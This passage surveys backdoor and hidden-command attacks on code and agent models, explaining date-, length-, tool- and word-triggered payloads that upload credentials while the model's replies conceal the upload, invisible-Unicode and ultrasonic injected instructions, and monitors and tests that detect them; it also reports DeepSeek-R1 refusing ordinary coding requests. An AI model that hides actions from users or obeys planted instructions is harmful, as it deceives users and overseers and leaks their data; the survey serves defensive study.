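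A comparison with the original model might reveal the attack. The abstract of *Poison with Style* reports a loss of less than 5% on two standard programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, but the detailed results show larger losses. The model with the input-checking backdoor fell from 85.4% to 80.0% on HumanEval and from 90.5% to 83.6% on MBPP. The model with the database backdoor fell to 73.8% on HumanEval.

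A formatting style is also a less precise trigger than a company's copyright notice. It affects everyone who uses the model with that formatter, so more people could notice the flaws. The payloads in this experiment were not well hidden, because Tran and colleagues counted a suggestion as vulnerable only if CodeQL, a widely used static analysis tool, flagged it. A company that ran the same checks on its finished code would have found every one.

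## Dates, input length and ordinary words as triggers in coding agents

When a coding agent's payload is a command, scanning the finished code can't stop it because the agent has already run it. The user may not be checking commands either. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) expect users to review each command at first, switch to automatic approval after a run of good results, and then read only the agent's summary.

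The user doesn't have to type the trigger. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) describe an earlier attack, BadAgent (2024), in which a chosen string set off harmful tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and the surrounding software carries out. The string worked both in the user's request and in material the agent came across while working. The Lazarus demonstration used a web server's error message in the same way. Files can also carry instructions that people can't see, though these work even on a model without a backdoor.

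### The agent's tools as the trigger

An attacker who uses a string in a file as the trigger has to get the agent to read that file. Haryati and Zychlinski, of the software security company JFrog, avoided this by using one of the agent's own tools as the trigger. They fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to react when it has a shell, which lets it run commands, on the first turn of a conversation. The training took about three hours on one Apple computer.

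When the model had access to a shell, it sent a secret out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then answered the user's question. It did this in all five tool-call formats used in training, and in all 20 trials in which its standing instructions told it not to. Direct questioning in ten further trials revealed nothing. The model behaved normally without a shell, so people who try it in a chat window before connecting it to an agent never activate the backdoor.

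Such a common trigger has a drawback for the attacker, because any test that includes a shell will activate it. Haryati and Zychlinski recommend that testers put decoy secrets in the sandbox and log the internet addresses looked up from it. A tester who does both should catch this payload on the first attempt.

### A date as the trigger

A dishonest publisher can keep a backdoor inactive throughout testing by setting it to trigger on a date that is still months away. Pallakonda and colleagues, at the company Armada, trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, to upload the user's credentials in 2026 but work normally in earlier years.

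Language models wrote the training conversations, in which an assistant completes software tasks by running commands. Each of 3,181 conversations appeared twice in the training data. One copy had a year from 2018 to 2025 and was otherwise unchanged. The other had the year 2026 and an added command that uploaded the computer's environment settings, where programs often keep passwords and keys. The command sent them to a storage address that did not exist, so nothing could leak during the research.

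The assistant's later messages were the same in both copies, so the training included no reply that mentioned the upload, and the model learned to leave it out. The original model mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies when the team gave it the same command and result, which shows that the omission came from the training.

The table compares the backdoored models with models trained only on the unaltered copies. The last column shows how often each model made the tool call the user wanted when the trigger was absent.

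| Model | Attack success rate | False trigger rate | Correct tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, unaltered data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.7% |
| 4 billion weights, backdoored | 99.6% | 0.3% | 88.0% |
| 8 billion weights, unaltered data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| 8 billion weights, backdoored | 99.7% | 0.6% | 89.3% |

In this test, the backdoored models never mentioned the upload in their replies. In 95 to 97% of cases, the upload came with the command the user needed, so the task still got done. The team also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded the upload when the date was right and penalised it otherwise, but this changed the attack success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. All the triggered conversations had a 2026 date, so the results don't show whether the models would keep uploading in 2027.

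#### How many poisoned conversations it took

Pallakonda and colleagues trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of poisoned and unaltered data, and counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations succeeded, and success became common from about 1,000. As in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. But the amount of unaltered data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 conversations, so this is weaker evidence about very large datasets.

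The ratio of poisoned to unaltered conversations did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. The false trigger rate was 2% or less in 31 of the 36 successful runs where poisoned conversations did not outnumber unaltered ones, but in only 7 of the 27 where they did.

Attack success depended largely on chance near the threshold. Four runs with identical data finished with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker who publishes the model can release the best of several runs.

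#### Detecting the hidden upload

The upload has to appear as a tool call before it can do harm, so a program that inspects every call can stop it. Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-stage monitor. A small classifier rates each command in about four milliseconds. If the rating is critical, a language model reads the conversation and checks whether the user's request justifies the command.

Across 10,007 commands, the recommended version caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate commands. At that rate, an agent that runs 200 legitimate commands a day would cause three or four false alarms. The classifier alone also caught every upload but wrongly flagged 16.35% of the legitimate commands. The recommended version added an average delay of about half a second per command.

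The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that other attacks would be caught, because every malicious command in the test was the same. That command uploaded data to an unfamiliar address, which looks suspicious by itself. A payload disguised as part of the agent's normal work would be a harder test.

Anyone who has the weights can also look for the payload by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. If the model gives possible next token i a score z_i, the probability of choosing it at temperature T is:

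```
p(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)
```

If a model favours a normal continuation over the hidden upload by 10,000 to 1 at T = 1, the ratio falls to 100 to 1 at T = 2, so a tester who runs many prompts is likely to see the upload even without the trigger. At T = 2, the six backdoored models produced the upload for 2.1 to 4.1% of prompts with an earlier date, while the models trained on unaltered data never did. The team searched for text it knew was in the payload, which a real tester couldn't do. A tester could use the monitor's classifier instead, but the team did not try this.

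The third method compares the suspect's weights with those of the original model. All fine-tuning changes the weights, so the question is whether they changed more than honest training would explain. The team measured this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

```
KS = max over x of | F_suspect(x) − F_original(x) |
```

F(x) is the share of weights that are no greater than x. The largest KS value was 2.2 times as high in the smaller backdoored model as in its honestly trained counterpart, and about 1.5 times as high in the larger one. To make this comparison, a model-sharing site would have to train an honest counterpart by the same recipe, which a dishonest publisher can misstate. The comparison also used only one honest model of each size, so it is unclear how much the statistic varies between ordinary training runs.

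### The length of the input

A trigger can be the length of the input rather than its content. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), Wen, Russinovich and colleagues from the Institute of Science Tokyo and Microsoft trained models to react to the number of tokens in the input. They point out that a conversation can reach the trigger length without the user doing anything unusual.

A language model can detect length because it needs to know the order of its tokens. Many open-weight models use rotary position embedding, which turns the numbers representing each token by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model works out how much the token at position m should draw on the token at position n, it computes:

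```
score(m, n) = (R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_(n−m) k)
```

Here q and k are lists of numbers computed from the two tokens, and R_m is the rotation for position m. The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance n − m. A longer input contains larger distances, so its length affects the model's calculations.

Wen and colleagues confirmed that a model trained to react to long inputs was reacting to the distances between tokens. The model sorted news articles by topic and had been trained to answer "World" whenever the input had at least 90 tokens. They gave it articles of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers. Adding 80 to every position made no difference, and the model answered "World" 24.2% of the time, about as often as that topic occurs. Doubling the spacing between positions raised the figure to 81.7%, and tripling the spacing raised it to 100%.

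#### Three experiments with different payloads

The main figures in the paper come from separate experiments. In the news-sorting experiment, 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average attack success rate of 91.4%. That attack only made the model give a wrong label, so the rate may not apply to an agent.

In another experiment, the payload was a tool call that emailed the conversation to an outside address. A leak counted as correct if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation.

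| Length of conversation | Trials | Wrote the email call | Included the right conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

The 75% figure comes from 24 of 32 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 87%. The lengths are also short for a coding agent, whose standing instructions and first opened file can exceed 700 tokens. With a threshold that low, the payload would appear almost immediately and a tester would see it. To delay the payload until late in a long job, the attacker would need a threshold many times higher, which the experiment did not test.

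In the third experiment, the model revealed the developer's private standing instructions when the user's input reached 64 tokens. It repeated even instructions it had never seen in training, so it had learned to copy whatever instructions it was given. Fine-tuning the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, lowered the attack success rate to about 40% but did not remove the backdoor. The team did not repeat this test on the email backdoor.

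Inputs slightly below the 64-token threshold sometimes produced the leak too, 55% of the time at 63 tokens and 15% of the time at 60. Wen and colleagues could sharpen such boundaries by adding more training examples just outside the trigger range, but this also made the backdoor less reliable inside it.

Filters that search for odd words can't detect a length trigger, because it doesn't depend on any particular word. One such filter, ONION, deletes words that make a text less predictable. At its most aggressive setting, it reduced the attack success rate only from 100% to 90.5%, and only because the deletions made some inputs too short to activate the trigger. A better way to test for a length trigger is to give the agent the same request at many different lengths and look for a sudden change in its behavior.

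### Ordinary words as a planted trigger

An attacker can also choose words that a certain group uses at work. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained agents to react when a question contained every word in a set of one to five words. One set, aimed at students of machine learning, was "gradient" and "homework". Another, aimed at people who stream video, was the names of a popular recording program and a streaming site. The words could appear anywhere in the question. Adding words limits the trigger to a smaller group and makes accidental activation less likely.

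Zhang and Pei used 2,500 poisoned examples for each set of words, mixed with similar questions that lacked the trigger. When the trigger appeared, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and sent this to the attacker's server, disguised as a search request. Many agents can search the web freely, so this payload resembles an agent's normal work more than the upload in *SilentCall* does. Pallakonda and colleagues note that several common filters failed to stop it.

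The attacker's server could also keep the backdoor active by putting the trigger words in its search results. If the agent repeats them in its answer, they remain in the conversation, and the user's next question can set off the payload without containing any of them.

### Political phrases and insecure code in DeepSeek-R1

Ordinary words may also affect a model's code when nobody has planted a trigger. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government.

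CrowdStrike, an American security company, wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the model's standing instructions. One version said only that the model was an assistant that writes code. The others added whom the code was for, where the customer was based, or both. CrowdStrike sent each of the 6,050 resulting prompts to each model five times, for 30,250 requests per model. It ran the downloaded weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

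A language model graded the security of every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the grader, a person scored 85 randomly chosen answers, and the grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable 19% of the time with no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is about eight more vulnerable answers in every hundred, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50%.

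DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, the model's written reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its final answer was only a short refusal.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The result had a working sign-up form, but anyone could open its administration page without logging in. Every repeated attempt had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely or without any protection. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws, but CrowdStrike gives no rates for it.

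#### How strong the evidence is

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked its worst results, because it gave a rate for only one very specific phrase. The numbers support his caution. Fifty tasks with five answers each make 250 answers per phrase, so the phrase's 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers and the baseline's 19% is about 48. If the answers were independent and the phrase had no effect, a difference this large would still occur about 3% of the time. Comparing 120 phrases with the baseline would therefore produce about four such differences by chance, and about half of those would be increases.

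CrowdStrike says that several phrases had statistically significant effects, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. Each of these appeared in many versions of the instructions, so the combined figures could be much stronger evidence than the one Tibet result, but CrowdStrike did not publish the combined figures. Grading errors would tend to hide a real difference if the grader made the same mistakes on all the code, but could create a false one if it graded answers that mentioned Tibet more harshly.

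The LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes four attempts to reproduce the effect. In two of them, a language model graded the code, first with scores from 1 to 5 and then with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. Another tested whether the phrases made DeepSeek-R1 worse at programming in general. The last used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a collection of security tests that a static analysis tool can grade. None showed a noticeable difference between two of CrowdStrike's main phrases and a neutral one.

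These attempts weaken the claim but don't refute it. The first collected five answers to each of 20 tasks, or 100 per phrase. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a test of that size would miss the difference about seven times in ten. About 85% of the answers counted as vulnerable even without a political phrase, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz had no background in security and noted that CrowdStrike's report left out many details needed to repeat the study. The static analysis test avoided the problem with the grader and used more samples, so it is the best evidence against a large effect.

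#### Possible explanations

Deliberate design is the least likely explanation, though it is the most alarming. US congressman Darin LaHood told Politico that the study showed the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. As a backdoor, however, the Tibet phrase would have an attack success rate of 27.2% and a false trigger rate of 19%, compared with 99.6% and 0.3% for the date in *SilentCall*. An attacker who controlled the training could do far better. These rates alone can't rule out a deliberate backdoor, because a very weak effect would be easier to deny, but CrowdStrike also thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code.

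CrowdStrike suggests instead that the insecure code is a side effect of political training. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained its model to treat certain groups as undesirable, the model might have learned to respond badly to them in general, including when it writes code. Researchers have seen a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks. The refusals show that DeepSeek-R1 treats Falun Gong as a special case, but they don't show that the same training made its code less secure. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the political material and one without, and comparing their code.

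An early result is hard to explain by Chinese politics alone. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reported that CrowdStrike had found nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State. Most governments consider it a terrorist organisation, so a Western model might also be reluctant to help it. CrowdStrike tested Western models with the same phrases but published only their baseline rates and a general remark about refusals, so readers can't tell whether those models' code got worse too.

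The effect could also be more general, since irrelevant details can slightly change the quality of code from other companies' models. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, collected more than 35,000 programs after adding to programming problems descriptions of 18 users who varied in nationality, gender and experience. The descriptions lowered the share of correct programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.54 percentage points on average, but improved the results of GPT-OSS-120B. They had no consistent effect on security flaws, so this study gives no reason to expect a specific group to receive less secure code.

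Relevant context has more varied effects. In *Usability as a Weapon* (2026), prompts that presented security as an obstacle to flexibility made GPT-5.2-chat write insecure code in 98.1% of cases. Unlike the word "Tibet", those prompts gave the model a reason to drop a protection. *SoK* (2025), which examines security problems in AI coding tools, reports that showing insecure code to six models increased vulnerable output by only 1.0 to 5.5%, which could be due to chance.

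Tests of later models have looked at political answers more than at code. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes work by the company CTGT on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which still refused political questions or gave answers favourable to China. CTGT then trained another model on V4 Flash's output, and the new model did not censor its answers in the same way. For code, CrowdStrike had found the opposite, with a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often showing even stronger biases than R1. Semafor adds that nobody has produced solid evidence of hidden security backdoors in Chinese models.

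A company can test its own agent without first determining what causes the flaws. CrowdStrike recommends testing an agent in the environment where it will work, because general benchmarks leave out the company's details. The simplest test is to run the same coding tasks with and without the company's name, location and line of business in the standing instructions, and compare the flaws across several hundred answers.

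## Commands hidden from people in sound and in source text

An attacker doesn't need a backdoor if a machine can pick up a command that people nearby don't notice. A speech recogniser may detect words in what sounds like noise, a microphone can turn ultrasound into speech, and a language model can read characters that an editor doesn't display. These commands are crafted inputs, so inspecting a model's weights or training data doesn't help against them.

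### Speech that sounds like noise

In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) distorted spoken commands so that phones could still recognise them but people mostly could not. Speech recognisers of the time cut a recording into frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduced each frame to a few numbers describing its main frequencies. The team converted a command into these numbers and then back into sound, which removed details that help people understand speech but that the recogniser did not use. They adjusted the settings until they could no longer make out the words but the recogniser still accepted the command.

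The researchers played three commands to an iPhone 6 and a Samsung Galaxy S4 from about three metres away, with background noise. Paid online workers transcribed the same commands. The table shows how often the phones recognised the commands and how often the workers understood them.

| Command | Phones: normal / distorted | People: normal / distorted |
|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% / 95% | 89% / 22% |
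| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% / 45% | 69% / 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% / 40% | 87% / 94% |

The attempt to hide the command "Call 911" failed because people understood the distorted version even better than the normal one. The team had thought it was unintelligible, but it is hard to judge how clear speech is when you already know the words, and hard to predict which phrases other people will guess.

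A second attack used full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser. A program searched for any sound that Sphinx would match to the right sequence of speech sounds, instead of distorting a recording. The program used about four frames for each speech sound, compared with about a dozen in normal speech, because Sphinx was much less sensitive to duration than people are. It also played and re-recorded its results to correct for the loudspeaker, so one command took 32 hours to make.

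Sphinx recognised that command in 82 of 100 attempts from half a metre away. People transcribed such commands 377 times, and only one transcription had the right meaning. When a command came between two normal sentences, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it. Listeners could still hear a burst of noise, however. Sphinx also used an older design than the neural networks in current speech recognisers.

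### Ultrasound that becomes speech in the microphone

A year later, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, sent commands that people could not hear at all. They used amplitude modulation, in which the command controls the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone called the carrier. The simplest case replaces the command with a single test tone. If f_m is the frequency of the test tone and f_c that of the carrier, the loudspeaker plays:

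```
s(t) = [1 + d · cos(2π f_m t)] · cos(2π f_c t)
```

Here d, between 0 and 1, sets how much the strength varies. With a 400 Hz test tone and a 25 kHz carrier, this sound contains only three frequencies (24.6, 25.0 and 25.4 kHz). All are above 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing.

An ideal microphone would output an exact copy of this signal, and a filter later in the circuit would remove it. A real microphone and its amplifier also add a small amount of the signal squared:

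```
output = A · s(t) + B · s(t)²
```

Since cos²(x) = ½ + ½ cos(2x), the squared part equals:

```
B · s(t)² = (B/2) · [1 + d · cos(2π f_m t)]² · [1 + cos(4π f_c t)]
```

The final cosine produces only frequencies around 50 kHz, which the filter removes. Expanding the rest gives:

```
constant + B·d · cos(2π f_m t) + (B·d²/4) · cos(4π f_m t)
```

The middle term is the original 400 Hz tone, now an audible-range signal inside the device. The last term is distortion at 800 Hz, with at most a quarter of the tone's amplitude. The filter passes both because they lie in the frequency range of normal speech. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) gives the same result for a whole spoken command, which comes out with its square added as distortion.

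A spoken command occupies frequencies on both sides of the carrier, so the carrier has to be well above 20 kHz for the whole signal to be inaudible. If the command contains frequencies up to 6 kHz, the carrier must be above 26 kHz.

#### Devices and distances

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 types of device, including phones, a smart speaker and a car, and succeeded with nearly all of them. For selected devices, the table gives the maximum distance for transcribing a command perfectly after someone activated the assistant by hand, and the maximum distance for waking the assistant with ultrasound.

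| Device | Command | Wake word |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | 10 cm | Not tested |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Failed | 2 cm |

The differences come mostly from the microphones and circuits, since Siri ran on both the easiest and the hardest phone to attack. Noise also mattered, as an Apple Watch obeyed "turn on airplane mode" every time in office noise but only 30% of the time in street noise.

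These distances required a laboratory signal generator and a special loudspeaker. A portable version, made from a phone and less than $3 of extra parts, reached 27 cm. Other researchers extended the range. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports a 100% success rate against an Android phone at three metres and 80% against an Amazon Echo at two metres. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), a group using several ultrasonic loudspeakers together reached 7.6 metres.

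### Tests on audio language models

Newer devices are still vulnerable to ultrasonic commands. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 audio language models with hidden commands that overlapped a user's own request. The commands used ten disguises, including ultrasound, noise-like distortion, fast speech and foreign languages. Many began with a phrase such as "task updated" so the model would treat them as new instructions.

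The hidden commands succeeded 49% of the time on average. Ultrasonic commands succeeded 82% of the time and foreign-language commands 72%, but whispered ones only 6%. Gemini 3 Pro followed the most hidden commands, 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the fewest, 27%. A model that understands speech better also understands more of an attacker's speech, so Flash-Lite's lower rate probably doesn't mean it was more secure. Without an attack, it carried out only 42% of normal requests correctly, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro.

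The team mixed these sounds in software, which leaves out the microphone that an ultrasonic attack depends on, so its physical tests are better evidence. On a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in agent, ultrasonic commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few of the 20 volunteers noticed anything. One command made the phone text the user's location to the attacker. In another physical test, at half a metre, the average success rate for all ten disguises fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the microphone to 28% when it was at a right angle.

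Attackers may not need special loudspeakers either. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a commercial loudspeaker to send long spoken prompts to speech-driven models at 17 to 22 kHz. Thirty-two listeners could not tell recordings with the hidden signal from those without it.

#### Commands inside audio files

An attacker can also hide a command in a song or meeting recording that somebody later gives to an audio language model. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a faint, echo-like change to 15-second clips. A program adjusted the change until the model answered with text the attacker had chosen, such as a tool call. Because an attacker can't know what the user will ask, the program tried each clip with 100 different requests while making these adjustments.

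The team then tested each clip with 100 new requests. Across 13 open-weight models, the average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. The team also selected clips that had succeeded on an open-weight version and tried them on related commercial models. These clips caused unauthorised tool use in 58% of attempts on a Microsoft model and in 65% and 41% on two Mistral models.

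The claim that people can't notice the change has weaker support. The team tested this with numerical scores, not listeners. The scores compared the altered clip with a version that had ordinary echo, so they don't measure the effect of the echo itself.

### Accidental wake-ups

Devices also respond to sounds that nobody intended as a command. A wake-word detector gives each sound a score and accepts anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the device miss fewer real requests but respond to more speech that only resembles the wake word.

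*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020) examined the wake-word software of a first-generation Amazon Echo. The device's detector scored sounds from 0 to 1 and normally accepted anything above 0.57. During music or a call, when the wake word is harder to pick out, the threshold fell to 0.43. If a sound passed, the Echo sent the audio to Amazon, where a larger model checked for the wake word again. If that model rejected it, the Echo stopped after uploading one or two seconds of sound. If both models wrongly detected the wake word, the Echo could upload ten seconds or more of private conversation.

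The team played television programmes, news and speech recordings to 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers. It also searched a pronouncing dictionary for words and short phrases that sound like each wake word, and had a speech synthesiser read them aloud. It found accidental wake-ups for every speaker and published more than 1,000 verified examples. That total depends on how much audio the team tried, so it can't be used to estimate how often a speaker will wake by accident in a household. Manufacturers have also had years since then to change their detectors.

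Attackers can use near matches on purpose. Schönherr and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which Google's assistant mistook "cocaine noodles" for "OK Google", which let the researchers send texts and open websites. Amazon had a related problem with advertisements that contain its wake word, so it gave each Echo a list of 50 audio fingerprints to recognise and ignore, mostly of current advertisements.

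### Source code that looks different to a compiler

In source code, the gap between person and machine comes from the way software displays text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes control characters for mixing languages such as English with Arabic or Hebrew, which are written from right to left. These characters change the order in which letters appear on the screen but not the order in which the file stores them:

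```
stored:      a b c [right-to-left override] d e f
displayed:   a b c f e d
```

Boucher and Anderson (2021), in *Trojan Source*, used these control characters to write programs that do something different from what a reviewer sees. A compiler, which turns source code into a running program, reads characters in their stored order. An attacker can therefore make a security check look active when the compiler treats it as a comment and ignores it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), citing Boucher and Anderson, explains that most compilers accept the characters inside comments and quoted text. It adds that the same trick can deceive someone approving a coding agent's commands, because the command on the screen may not be the one that runs.

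Reordering is one of four such tricks that *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) tested on GPT models. The others use invisible characters, backspace characters that hide earlier ones, and lookalike letters from other alphabets.

After the 2021 disclosure, the developers of the programming language Rust changed its compiler to reject by default any text-reordering characters in comments and quoted text. GitHub began showing a warning on files that contain these characters.

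### Invisible instructions for coding assistants

A language model can follow instructions in text that a compiler would ignore, so an attacker who targets a coding assistant doesn't need to change the program. Invisible characters can encode a whole sentence. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) describes a code in which one zero-width character stands for 0 and another for 1. At eight digits per letter, a 50-letter instruction takes 400 invisible characters.

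Rule files are a convenient place to hide such an instruction. They contain a project's standing instructions for coding assistants, for example on naming and security, and developers often copy them from other projects. In March 2025 the company Pillar Security demonstrated the attack on two popular assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. It called the method "Rules File Backdoor", although the attack doesn't alter the model. When a user asked Cursor for a simple web page, the assistant followed the hidden text, added a script from an outside address, and didn't mention the script in its reply.

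Both vendors initially said that users are responsible for reviewing the assistants' output. In May 2025, GitHub extended its website's warning to files that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning helps only people who view the file on the website, and an assistant may read a copy that nobody has opened.

How well invisible instructions work depends on the model and its tools. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) analysed 8,308 outputs from five models and found that the models followed such instructions orders of magnitude more often when they had access to tools. This is probably because a model that can run code can write a short program to decode the characters. Hints about the hidden text also increased compliance, and models from different companies were vulnerable to different encodings. A chat test without tools could miss the problem, as it could with JFrog's backdoor, which needed a shell.

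### Defences for sound and text

Hidden characters are easier to detect than hidden sounds because a file stores every character exactly. A program can check each one against a list of invisible characters, and a person can see them in a hex editor, which shows a file's raw bytes. Software that receives audio often has no comparable evidence. Ling and colleagues found that two of three recording devices removed the high frequencies after the microphone had turned them into speech. A detector that looks for leftover ultrasound can't work on such devices.

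#### Filtering ultrasound and detecting distorted speech

The most direct protection against ultrasonic commands is to block ultrasound before it reaches the amplifier. Zhang and colleagues recommended microphones that suppress it, and cited the iPhone 6 Plus, which resisted their attack well. *MetaGuardian* (2025) notes that changing commercial microphones or adding external filters is difficult in practice. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes playing a second inaudible signal that disrupts ultrasonic commands without affecting normal speech. The paper also describes an attack that sends ultrasound through solid material to get past barriers.

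None of these measures stops a command in the audible range, and filters at the microphone can't stop a command in an audio file, which never passes through the user's microphone. Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier that caught 99.8% of their distorted phone commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of normal ones. It had not been trained on the noise-like commands made for Sphinx, and caught only 69% of them. For their altered files, Chen and colleagues trained a detector on how strongly a model's answer depended on the audio compared with the user's request. It found 93% of the altered clips, but only 69% once the attacker weakened the answer's dependence on the audio.

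#### Recognising the speaker

A device could instead obey only its owner's voice. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then tried to wake it with 89 others, of which 35 succeeded. An attacker with recordings of the owner could improve the chance of success by cloning the owner's voice. Owners of smart speakers usually want guests to be able to use them, and Schönherr and colleagues found that voice profiles personalised the answers but did not control who could wake the speaker.

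Liu and colleagues, who tested the 11 audio language models, built a defence that doesn't rely on recognising the user's voice. It separates overlapping sounds, checks whether they come from the same speaker, and blocks the request if a second voice says something meaningful. The defence cut the success rate of ultrasonic commands from 82% to 34% and of foreign-language commands from 72% to 29%. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of normal requests in stations, streets, buses and parks, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting with several people talking. The team acknowledges that a recording or clone of the user's voice could also get past it.

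#### Displaying or rejecting invisible characters

For text, *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original file with a cleaned copy and raising an alert if cleaning removed any control characters. Checking only the cleaned copy is not enough if the model still receives the original. The paper also recommends banning invisible characters in code unless the programmer writes them as visible codes.

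Invisible characters are hard to display reliably. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found that 130 were invisible in all three. Some of these may be visible in other programs, so two people can open the same file and see different things. Banning all invisible characters would damage legitimate text, because Persian spelling and many emoji use zero-width characters.

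Even with a strict ban, an attacker can still use look-alike letters, which are visible and normal in their own alphabets. An attacker can also write a harmful instruction in plain English in the middle of a long rule file and count on nobody reading it.

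## Why ordinary testing misses a trigger

A program can check a file for invisible characters because somebody has listed them. A tester who suspects a backdoor has no such list, since the attacker could have chosen almost anything as the trigger. Trying every possibility works only for very short triggers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^10 sequences of two tokens. At a million tests a second, a generous assumption for a large model, a tester could check them all in under three hours. Three tokens take far longer:

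```
100,000³ = 10^15 sequences
10^15 / (1,000,000 per second) = 10^9 seconds ≈ 32 years
```

A fourth token raises this to about 3.2 million years. Testing every possible sound would take even longer, since one second of audio at 16 kHz, with 16 bits per sample, has about 10^77,000 possible versions, although many sound alike.

These figures are for a model that reacts only to the exact trigger. Models often react to a fragment of it too, which makes a guided search much faster than blind guessing. But ordinary testing just runs the model on typical inputs and checks the results, without searching for triggers.

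### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a model passes n tests without misbehaving once. If it misbehaves on a share p of inputs, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n          because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
```

If a model passes 3,000 tests, a tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on less than 0.1% of inputs. This holds only if the test inputs are a random sample of what the model will receive in use.

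The door chime in the earlier example occurs in one request out of 10,000 and produces the payload 92% of the time. Even a perfect random sample of 3,000 requests has only a 24% chance of revealing the backdoor, and a 95% chance requires about 32,600 requests. If the attacker supplies the trigger, it may never occur in ordinary requests, in which case no number of ordinary tests will reveal the backdoor. The bound is still correct for the requests the tester sampled, but the attacker can send the trigger as often as they like.

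*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. The company could still have planted a backdoor that makes the model approve any application with certain small changes, such as different final digits in the loan amount. It could then sell those changes to applicants.

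The 3/n rule also holds only if the tester recognises every payload. If a code scanner detects only half of the insecure suggestions, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### Why benchmark scores stay normal

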